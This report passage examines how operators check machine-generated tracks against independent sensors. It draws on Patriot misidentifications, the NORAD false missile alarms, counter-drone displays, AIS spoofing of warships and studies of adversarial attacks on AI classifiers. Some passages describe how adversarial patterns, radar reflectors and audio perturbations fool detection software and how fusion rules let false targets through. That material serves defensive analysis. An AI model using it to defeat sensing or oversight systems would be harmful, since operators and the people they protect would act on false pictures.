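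Friendly aircraft also far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine Patriot engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days. If the software had mistaken one flight in a thousand for a missile, it would have produced 41 false missile tracks, more than four times the number of real ones. An operator therefore needed much stronger evidence to conclude that a track was a missile than in the worked example, where the starting odds were 1 to 10.

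Hawley reports that operational tests had shown Patriot's software could misclassify tracks, but operator training did not include this information. He describes a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Bode and Watts argue that people can't exercise meaningful control over such a system unless they understand its known weaknesses, such as those in track classification.

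The Defense Science Board also found that the wider air defence network could not reliably match tracks between different sensors. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The board recommended giving operators more control over the system's main actions, but even with that control, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would still have lacked the IFF codes and a view of the wider air picture.

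### The missile warning alarms of 1979 and 1980

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), run by the United States and Canada, analysed satellite and radar reports for signs of a missile attack on North America and sent the results to other command posts. Two of these, the Pentagon's command centre and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled US nuclear bombers, also received some warning data directly from the sensors.

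On 9 November 1979, screens at three US command centers falsely showed a large Soviet attack. The displays showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified US documents. According to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, simulated data had accidentally entered the live computer system. Early accounts gave the cause as a wrongly loaded training tape, but NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that months of tests had failed to reproduce the exact fault.

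Officials at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon used their direct links to the sensors to find anomalies in less than 60 seconds, according to a declassified memo published by the National Security Archive. NORAD's own staff began to see inconsistencies after about a minute. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that radar sites also told the warning centre they were not seeing an attack.

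The false data ran for three minutes, but NORAD took eight minutes from its first appearance to conclude firmly that no attack was under way, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. By then, ten fighters had taken off in response, as had the aircraft from which the president would have directed a nuclear war, though the president was not on board.

The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes Robert Gates, a former White House official who later became defence secretary. According to Gates, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, knew the president would have only three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when an aide phoned to say that other warning systems had reported no launches. Staff had found the first signs of an error well within the three to seven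 minutes, but NORAD's formal assessment took longer.

The false alarm of 3 June 1980 shows more clearly how the second route helped. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) reconstructs it for the US Senate. At about 2:26 a.m., a display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. Staff phoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but bomber crews still went to their aircraft and started the engines. The display cleared, then showed an attack by land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

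Staff at the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong, for three reasons:

- The displays fed directly by the sensors showed no missiles.
- The sequence of launches made no sense as an attack.
- Different command posts had received different numbers.

The cause was a faulty chip in the equipment that prepared NORAD's messages. NORAD constantly sent test messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some zeros with twos. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no display of what they were sending. Engineers later added a display and changed the format of the test messages. The centres also kept voice lines permanently open so that staff could quickly identify false displays, according to a document published by the National Security Archive.

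Strategic Air Command also changed its procedure. Its duty officer had orders to alert the bomber force at any indication of an attack. Under the new instructions, the officer would usually compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first.

For submarine-launched missiles, each command post could compare two computed displays, one based on data straight from the sensors and one on NORAD's analysis, so no one had to read raw radar echoes. A fault in NORAD's message equipment could affect only the second display. Most of the other radars sent their data only to NORAD, so staff elsewhere could not check those reports in the same way.

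The alarms came from computer faults, and an adversary faking an attack could avoid some of the clues that exposed them. A carefully planned fake would follow a sensible sequence and show every command post the same numbers. Direct links would still expose false data that entered at NORAD's computers, but they would not expose a false signal that reached the sensors, because it would appear on both displays. Exposing that signal would take a different kind of measurement, such as the satellite images that reveal false ship tracks. The warning system had some of this protection, since satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine and radars tracked the missile itself.

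### Verifying a fused track

*Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* (Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere, 2026) examines how operators check tracks on systems that detect small drones. These systems may combine radar, radio receivers, cameras and microphones. The operator must distinguish drones from birds and harmless aircraft, and in the most dangerous situations may have only a few tens of seconds to detect the threat and respond. The study draws on simulated and operational systems and on trials of equipment from several manufacturers.

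On the displays that worked best, selecting a track automatically pointed a camera at the object. A small panel showed the latest camera image, the object's recent path and any identifying radio signals, so operators could compare them without searching through several windows. Operators could also replay the last 15 to 30 seconds, which helped them recover a track after an object passed out of sight.

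The better displays also showed some information that an ordinary symbol leaves out. A halo around the symbol faded as the data aged, an ellipse showed how uncertain the position was, and small bars showed how much each sensor had contributed. When the software changed an object's classification, a short explanation of which sensors or features had caused the change helped operators judge how much to trust the new classification.

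Doroftei and colleagues say the automatic camera and evidence panel had a "clear, measurable impact", but they do not publish the measurements. Most of the performance measures they recommend concern speed, such as the time from an alert to a decision on whether the object is a threat. They also recommend measuring false alarms, but not how often an operator confirms a false track. A display could therefore score well on speed by helping operators accept false tracks faster.

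The sensor bars would not have solved the problem in the F/A-18 case, because they would not show that two radars, each with its own bar, could make the same classification error. An operator would need to know which sensors share software, receive data from one another or respond to the same signal.

A camera gives more independent evidence, but it may be hard to tell why it shows no drone. Fog can hide a real drone, and a drone that flies itself may not send the radio signals that a receiver detects. A track supported only by radar could therefore be a false echo or a real drone that the other sensors can't detect. The operator can say that the track is unconfirmed, but can't conclude that it is false.

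### Reviews that leave no record

Inquiries usually follow accidents and serious alarms, so they provide little evidence about the false tracks that operators dismiss. Hawley notes that two of the 11 US Patriot engagements in 2003, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. That percentage doesn't measure how often crews accepted false missile tracks, because it leaves out the ones they correctly dismissed. The two mistakes would be 2% of the false tracks if crews had dismissed another 98, but half if they had dismissed only two.

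Patriot operators probably dismissed at least some of the false tracks on their displays. A 2004 article in the AI Incident Database quotes Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a Patriot unit. Riggs described operators seeing false missile tracks, some with no real object behind them, and wondering whether the tracks were "a figment of a computer's imagination".

A correct decision is sometimes recorded only because it happened alongside a mistake. In December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired missiles at two friendly jets over the Red Sea within about a minute, destroying one and missing the other. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it. Investigators concluded that the captain "had low situational awareness" and that the ship's team could not help the captain regain it. If the crew had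 held fire on all three jets, the public might never have heard about the misidentifications.

Missile warning staff kept better records. Hart and Goldwater report that between January 1979 and June 1980, duty officers held 147 conferences about detections of possible threats to North America. Only four events led to the next stage, a threat assessment conference with more senior officials. GAO counts a fifth, on 6 June 1980, when engineers reproduced the chip fault during testing.

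In one of these events, in March 1980, the Soviet Union launched several missiles from the Kuril Islands as part of an exercise, and one missile's possible paths extended as far as Alaska, Canada and Oregon. Odom (1980) told the White House in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the conference had ended after five minutes, once staff knew that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east. The missiles were real, but staff had time to see where they landed and so could rule out an attack.

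Even these counts do not show how well staff could tell a real attack from a false one, because no attack took place. An officer who dismissed every warning would have had a perfect record. Hart and Goldwater asked whether staff would have recognised a real attack if false data had arrived first, which cannot be determined from these alarms. An adversary might send false tracks to make operators distrust the real ones that followed.

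NORAD staff estimated that computer or communications faults produced false information two or three times a year, but nobody recorded these incidents before June 1980. Doroftei and colleagues recommend that counter-drone systems save the sensor data and log a reason whenever an operator dismisses an alert. Researchers could then study false tracks that operators rejected as well as those that led to accidents, although a deception that nobody noticed would still appear in the log as a real drone.

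## Checks against a second sensor

A reviewer who can't tell from a radar image whether a tank is real may be able to check the label against another measurement. If that measurement shows an empty field, the label is wrong, however convincing the image looks. Student pilots with false navigation data could use an unaffected map in the same way. This check doesn't require the reviewer to interpret spoofed data, but it does require a measurement that the adversary didn't also affect.

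### What makes a check independent

Two sensors can agree because the same deception affected both. Ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS), and usually get the position from satellite navigation signals such as GPS. *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation* (2026) describes incidents in the eastern Mediterranean in 2023 and 2024 in which false satellite signals reached the separate receivers of more than 100 ships at once and shifted the ships' reported positions to airports.

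Agreement among ships' position reports can be a warning sign of spoofing. *SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026) looks for ships whose reported positions jump impossibly far, then keeps only events in which several ships appear to jump together from one area to another. The paper cautions that AIS data alone can't establish the cause, because gaps in the data and other faults sometimes produce similar patterns.

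Sensors can also share processing, as the two Patriot batteries that mistook the same jet for a missile probably did. In other cases, one sensor determines where the other points. A camera that turns only towards objects a radar has reported can show that a reported vehicle isn't there, but it won't find one that the radar missed.

When the second sensor finds nothing, the value of that result depends on how reliably it would have detected a real object:

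new odds = old odds × P(nothing detected, if the object is real) / P(nothing detected, if it is false)

Suppose the odds are 10 to 1 that a reported ship is real, and the second sensor never reports a ship where there is none. If the second sensor detects 95% of real ships, a blank result multiplies the odds by 0.05, which leaves them at 1 to 2. If it detects only half of them, a blank result still leaves the odds at 5 to 1 that the ship is real.

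### RAND's assessment

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a report from the US research organisation RAND, concludes that adversarial attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to US defence systems than academic research implies. It adds that combining different types of sensor can reduce the risk further.

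Zhang and colleagues describe a hypothetical search for a valuable enemy asset using cameras, SAR and intercepted communications. AI analyses the data, a fusion system combines the detections, and people review only the positive results. The enemy could hide the asset or use decoys to overwhelm the reviewers, but they studied only hiding. They also left out attacks in which an intruder alters data inside the system, although many of their tests altered data digitally to give the attacker the best possible conditions.

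To test cameras, researchers used a drone to film a Jeep with printed patterns designed to confuse three detection programs. Such patterns had cut detection to nearly zero in digital tests, but in the field they stopped working when the drone was above about 100 feet (30 m), because the camera could no longer show them clearly. The researchers estimated that a pattern might have to be as large as a football field to work against a distant aircraft.

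They also calculated that a pattern that worked in 99% of video frames would still let the software identify a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, since 1% of 30 frames per second is 0.3 frames per second. This assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated, but neighbouring frames show the same pattern from almost the same angle. The errors would probably come in long runs, so the vehicle could go undetected for much longer.

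For SAR, Zhang and colleagues added simulated reflectors to vehicles in scenes built from MSTAR chips. Their software's score for finding and naming vehicles fell from 57% to 32%, then recovered to 56% after they retrained it on vehicles with reflectors. Retraining works only if the defender knows about the attack. They argue that reflectors are a poor way to hide something because the bright spots attract attention and may prompt a human review or a camera flight. Lemeire and colleagues expect the opposite, but neither group tested this with people.

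The communications tests used a program that identifies speakers in Mandarin recordings. It was right 82% of the time on unaltered recordings, 70% with an adversarial perturbation, 56% with added static and 32% with a reduced sampling rate. The researchers concluded that simple methods worked better than adversarial ones, but they had designed the perturbation to fool speech-to-text software, which put it at a disadvantage in this comparison. In another example, transcription software transcribed "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward". The altered recording sounded no different to a person, so a reviewer who listened to it could have corrected the error without a second sensor.

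Zhang and colleagues relied on earlier research, an interview with a defence research expert and a study of a 2018 accident, and did not test whether sensor fusion stops these attacks. In the accident, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The car had a camera, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and two of the three failed to detect the pedestrian correctly. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times and discarded the pedestrian's earlier path each time. The researchers concluded that a simple majority vote between sensors can fail, and recommended software that keeps tracking an object when its label changes. Nobody was attacking the car, so the accident can't show how much fusion reduces the risk of an attack.

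### Hiding a target and inventing one

A fusion rule that makes real targets harder to hide can also make false ones easier to create. Suppose three independent sensors each detect 80% of real targets and wrongly report a target at 5% of empty locations. The table shows how often the system would report a target under each of three fusion rules.

| Sensors that must agree | Real target, no attack | Real target hidden from one sensor | False target created on one sensor |
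|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.2% | 96% | 100% |
| At least two | 89.6% | 64% | 9.8% |
| All three | 51.2% | 0% | 0.3% |

If a report from one sensor is enough to declare a target, an adversary gains little by hiding a target from one sensor, but can create a false target by fooling any one of them. If all three sensors must agree, the adversary has to fool all three to create a false target, but only one to hide a real target. RAND's conclusion is about hidden targets, so it gives little reassurance to a reviewer who must decide whether a reported target exists.

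The conclusion also applies differently to each type of sensor. It partly fits later work on SAR, since no one had demonstrated an adversarial attack against a working radar by 2025. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary with a transmitter could put false information anywhere in a SAR scene and fool both software and people. They leave this to a specialised study because it exploits the radar rather than the AI. A reviewer would still need a second sensor to catch the deception.

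For radio, the RAND tests covered only voices, not classifiers that identify a signal's modulation or recognise a radar by its transmissions. If a transmitter has altered its own signal, a second receiver elsewhere will pick up the same alteration. A camera might confirm that a transmitter is there, but it can't show the signal's modulation. Decoding the signal is a better check on the modulation label, even though it uses the same transmission.

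The report does not cover sonar. Radar barely penetrates seawater and light doesn't travel far in it, so the second sensor underwater is often another sonar. A diver or an underwater camera can inspect an object on the seabed from close range. An operator who hears a surface ship on sonar can check the software's label against radar or a satellite image, but neither would help with a submarine deep below the surface.

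### A maritime test of multi-sensor defences

Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025), in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, measured how well a system combining AIS, radar and camera data resisted false contacts. The data came from an uncrewed vessel operated by the University of Plymouth. Software looked for contacts in each type of data, then checked whether other sensors had a matching contact, whether the positions agreed, and whether details such as size were consistent. For example, a buoy's radar echo is too small to match an AIS message from an oil tanker.

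Each check raises or lowers the system's confidence in a contact:

final confidence = starting confidence + δ₁s₁ + δ₂s₂ + δ₃s₃

Here, s is +1 if the contact passes a check and −1 if it fails. The developer chooses the size of each adjustment, δ, and the software keeps the result between 0 and 1. If a contact starts at 0.7 and each adjustment is 0.3, failing all three checks reduces its confidence to 0, and passing all three raises it to 1.

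The table shows the average squared error, where the correct confidence is 1 for a real contact and 0 for a false one. Lower values are better.

| Test | Separate programs | Combined system |
|---|---|---|
| Real contacts, no attack | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| False object in the camera image | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| One false AIS or radar contact | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Three false AIS or radar contacts | 0.64 | 0.51 |
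| Five false AIS or radar contacts | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Adversarial perturbation creating false AIS and radar contacts | 0.50 | 0.32 |

The combined system completely rejected a single false contact, but with three its error was 0.51, which means its confidence in them was still typically about 0.7. The error was smaller with five contacts than with three, but in both cases it was far larger than with one. Walter and colleagues suggest that additional contacts help by giving the system more to compare, which could explain only the improvement from three to five. When there are several false contacts, a false AIS position may match a false radar echo, and the two then seem to confirm each other.

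The programs read all three types of data from a single image, which the researchers had made by combining screen recordings. The perturbation attack therefore created false contacts on both the AIS and radar displays by changing that one image. JPEG compression, a much simpler defence, reduced the error to 0.20, compared with 0.32 for the combined system. However, the researchers warn that compression can also remove small, distant boats.

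Walter and colleagues assume that radar spoofing is very difficult, especially if the false echo has to match the size of a large ship. Their experiment doesn't test that assumption, because they added false radar contacts to images instead of transmitting them to a working radar. The checks increased the system's processing time from 0.10 seconds to about 0.28 seconds, which is still fast enough for most decisions at sea. The researchers intend the system's confidence score to help a remote operator decide what to investigate, but they did not measure whether it improved operators' decisions.

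### Telling decoys from real equipment

In June 2026, the Danish Armed Forces tested decoys and concealment against SAR satellites. ICEYE's *What Danish military training revealed about SAR and decoys* explains that a decoy that looks like a tank to the eye may look quite different in a radar image, which depends on an object's material, shape and internal structure. SAR can therefore be an independent check on an ordinary photograph. SAR alone is a weaker check on the metal decoys in the exercise, which were built to reflect radar like real equipment.

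ICEYE, which sells the images, says it can distinguish decoys because of good image quality, repeated views from different angles and its target recognition software. It quotes Major General Jan Dam, commander of the Danish air and space force, as saying the company had shown that "targets can be distinguished day and night" with SAR. The Danish forces do not appear to have published their own account of the results.

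ICEYE doesn't report how many decoys the satellites imaged, how many passed as real, or how much real equipment the software or analysts mistook for decoys. It also doesn't report separate results for the metal decoys, which were the hardest test. The exercise shows that the Danish forces take satellite radar seriously as a threat to their camouflage, but a reviewer can't use it to estimate how often a SAR image would expose a decoy.

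### False positions of naval vessels

Satellite images have exposed false AIS tracks of warships. The investigation described in Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* began with nine Swedish naval vessels that appeared to be on manoeuvres on 4 and 5 February 2021. The Swedish Navy confirmed that the positions were false. Analyst Bjorn Bergman then found a pattern in the false messages and searched a worldwide AIS database for others like them.

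The search found nearly 100 naval vessels with suspicious tracks between August 2020 and July 2021. Wired's *Phantom Warships Are Courting Chaos in Conflict Zones* (2021) puts the total at more than 100, from at least 14 European countries, Russia and the US. The tracks at first looked the same as real ones, and some showed warships entering disputed waters.

Global Fishing Watch confirmed false positions for 15 vessels by comparing their tracks with radar and optical images from the European Sentinel satellites. For example, AIS placed the 100 m survey ship USNS Bruce C. Heezen in the North Sea on 18 September 2020. A radar image from that time showed no such ship. It clearly showed two nearby fishing trawlers, 35 m and 27 m long, so the radar could have detected a ship as large as the Heezen. When the analysts checked ordinary tracks from the same 15 vessels, they found a ship in the right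 place every time.

This check meets the conditions for independence well. A false AIS message does not affect a satellite's radar, and the satellite images the area whether or not a ship has reported a position there. However, the analysts used the suspicious tracks to choose which images to examine, so they could show that a ship was absent from its reported position but would not necessarily find its true one.

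Satellite images were not available to check every track. Sentinel-1 radar satellites imaged any given place in Europe about every other day. If the passes were evenly spaced, a false track lasting six hours would have had a 6/48, or 12.5%, chance of coinciding with one. On 26 November 2020, a short false track showed the destroyer USS Roosevelt inside Russian waters, but no image was available. In June 2021, AIS showed the British destroyer HMS Defender sailing from Odessa to occupied Crimea. A satellite might not have passed in time to check this track, but live webcam video showed the ship still in port.

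Collecting the evidence took much less time than using it. Bergmann's *Systematic AIS Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* (2021), a reprint, dates the original analysis to 29 July 2021, more than ten months after the satellite image of the Heezen's supposed position and nearly six months after the false Swedish tracks. Most of that time went into noticing the pattern, finding suitable images and confirming each ship's identity.

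SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026) finds that the operators of the tanker Skipper probably began falsifying its position in the Persian Gulf on 5 July 2025. A Sentinel-1 radar image from early the next morning showed no ship at the reported location, although the tanker is 333 m long. The image didn't show where the tanker had gone, but a tracking company spotted it at an Iranian oil terminal on 8 July. SkyTruth published its analysis about six months later, after the US Coast Guard had boarded the ship.

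The delay can be shorter when analysts are already watching an area. In November 2026, a nonexistent Iranian tanker appeared on AIS in the Strait of Hormuz, seemingly passing a US naval blockade. The company TankerTrackers declared the signal false within hours, and satellite images showed no matching ship, according to FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026), which cites other news outlets. Satellite images are also becoming more frequent. Schuler's *Kpler Expands 'Dark Fleet' Tracking With Airbus Satellite Deal* (2026) reports that the shipping data company Kpler is adding daily satellite images to help it follow ships that disappear from AIS.

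### When there is no second sensor

SAR is most useful at night and in cloudy weather, when an ordinary camera often can't check the radar image. An optical satellite might photograph a suspected decoy the next day, but by then a real vehicle could have moved. A second radar image may come sooner and from a different angle, though a metal decoy or a false transmission might affect it too.

Distance and size limit other checks. A ship's camera can't confirm a contact beyond the horizon, and a small object may be too faint for a satellite to detect. Global Fishing Watch considers Sentinel-1 reliable for ships over 50 m long, although rough seas can affect the images. The image of the Heezen's supposed position showed two smaller trawlers, but an image showing no vessel would be weaker evidence against a reported boat of that size than against a reported tanker.

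A target may also give a second sensor nothing to detect. Warships don't have to broadcast AIS, and a submarine or aircraft may keep its transmitters off. *We tracked a ship in North Korea's shadow fleet* (Hastings, Hasani and Goh, 2026) describes an oil tanker that stopped sending AIS signals for ten days in April 2023. Satellite images showed that it had stayed where it was, so a reviewer who treated the missing signal as evidence that it had left would have been wrong.

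Two kinds of evidence can help even when each is uncertain. In an evaluation of its drone defences, the Danish military (Forsvaret, 2026) counted just under 200 reports from its own units of objects in the air. Some might have been gliders or other harmless objects. In several cases, soldiers' sightings together with technical data indicated drones. Reports without such support were harder to resolve, but not necessarily false.

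Time is often the main limit on these checks. A shipping investigator can wait for the next satellite pass, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. ICEYE's account of a French exercise notes that a satellite image arriving hours later doesn't help a brigade commander who must choose targets now. Nordic Defence Sector's *From satellite to target in minutes* (2026), based on an interview with an ICEYE executive, says satellites identify targets in near real time. Faster radar images help reviewers only if the checks speed up too. If the radar can identify a target in minutes but the next optical image is a day away, the reviewer must decide from the radar alone or wait.

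When a reviewer has only seconds to decide, the second sensor must already be covering the same area, and its result must reach the reviewer before they act. Counter-drone displays that automatically turn a camera towards a radar track meet this need at short range in clear weather. Beyond the camera's range, the operator may have to rely on the radar track.
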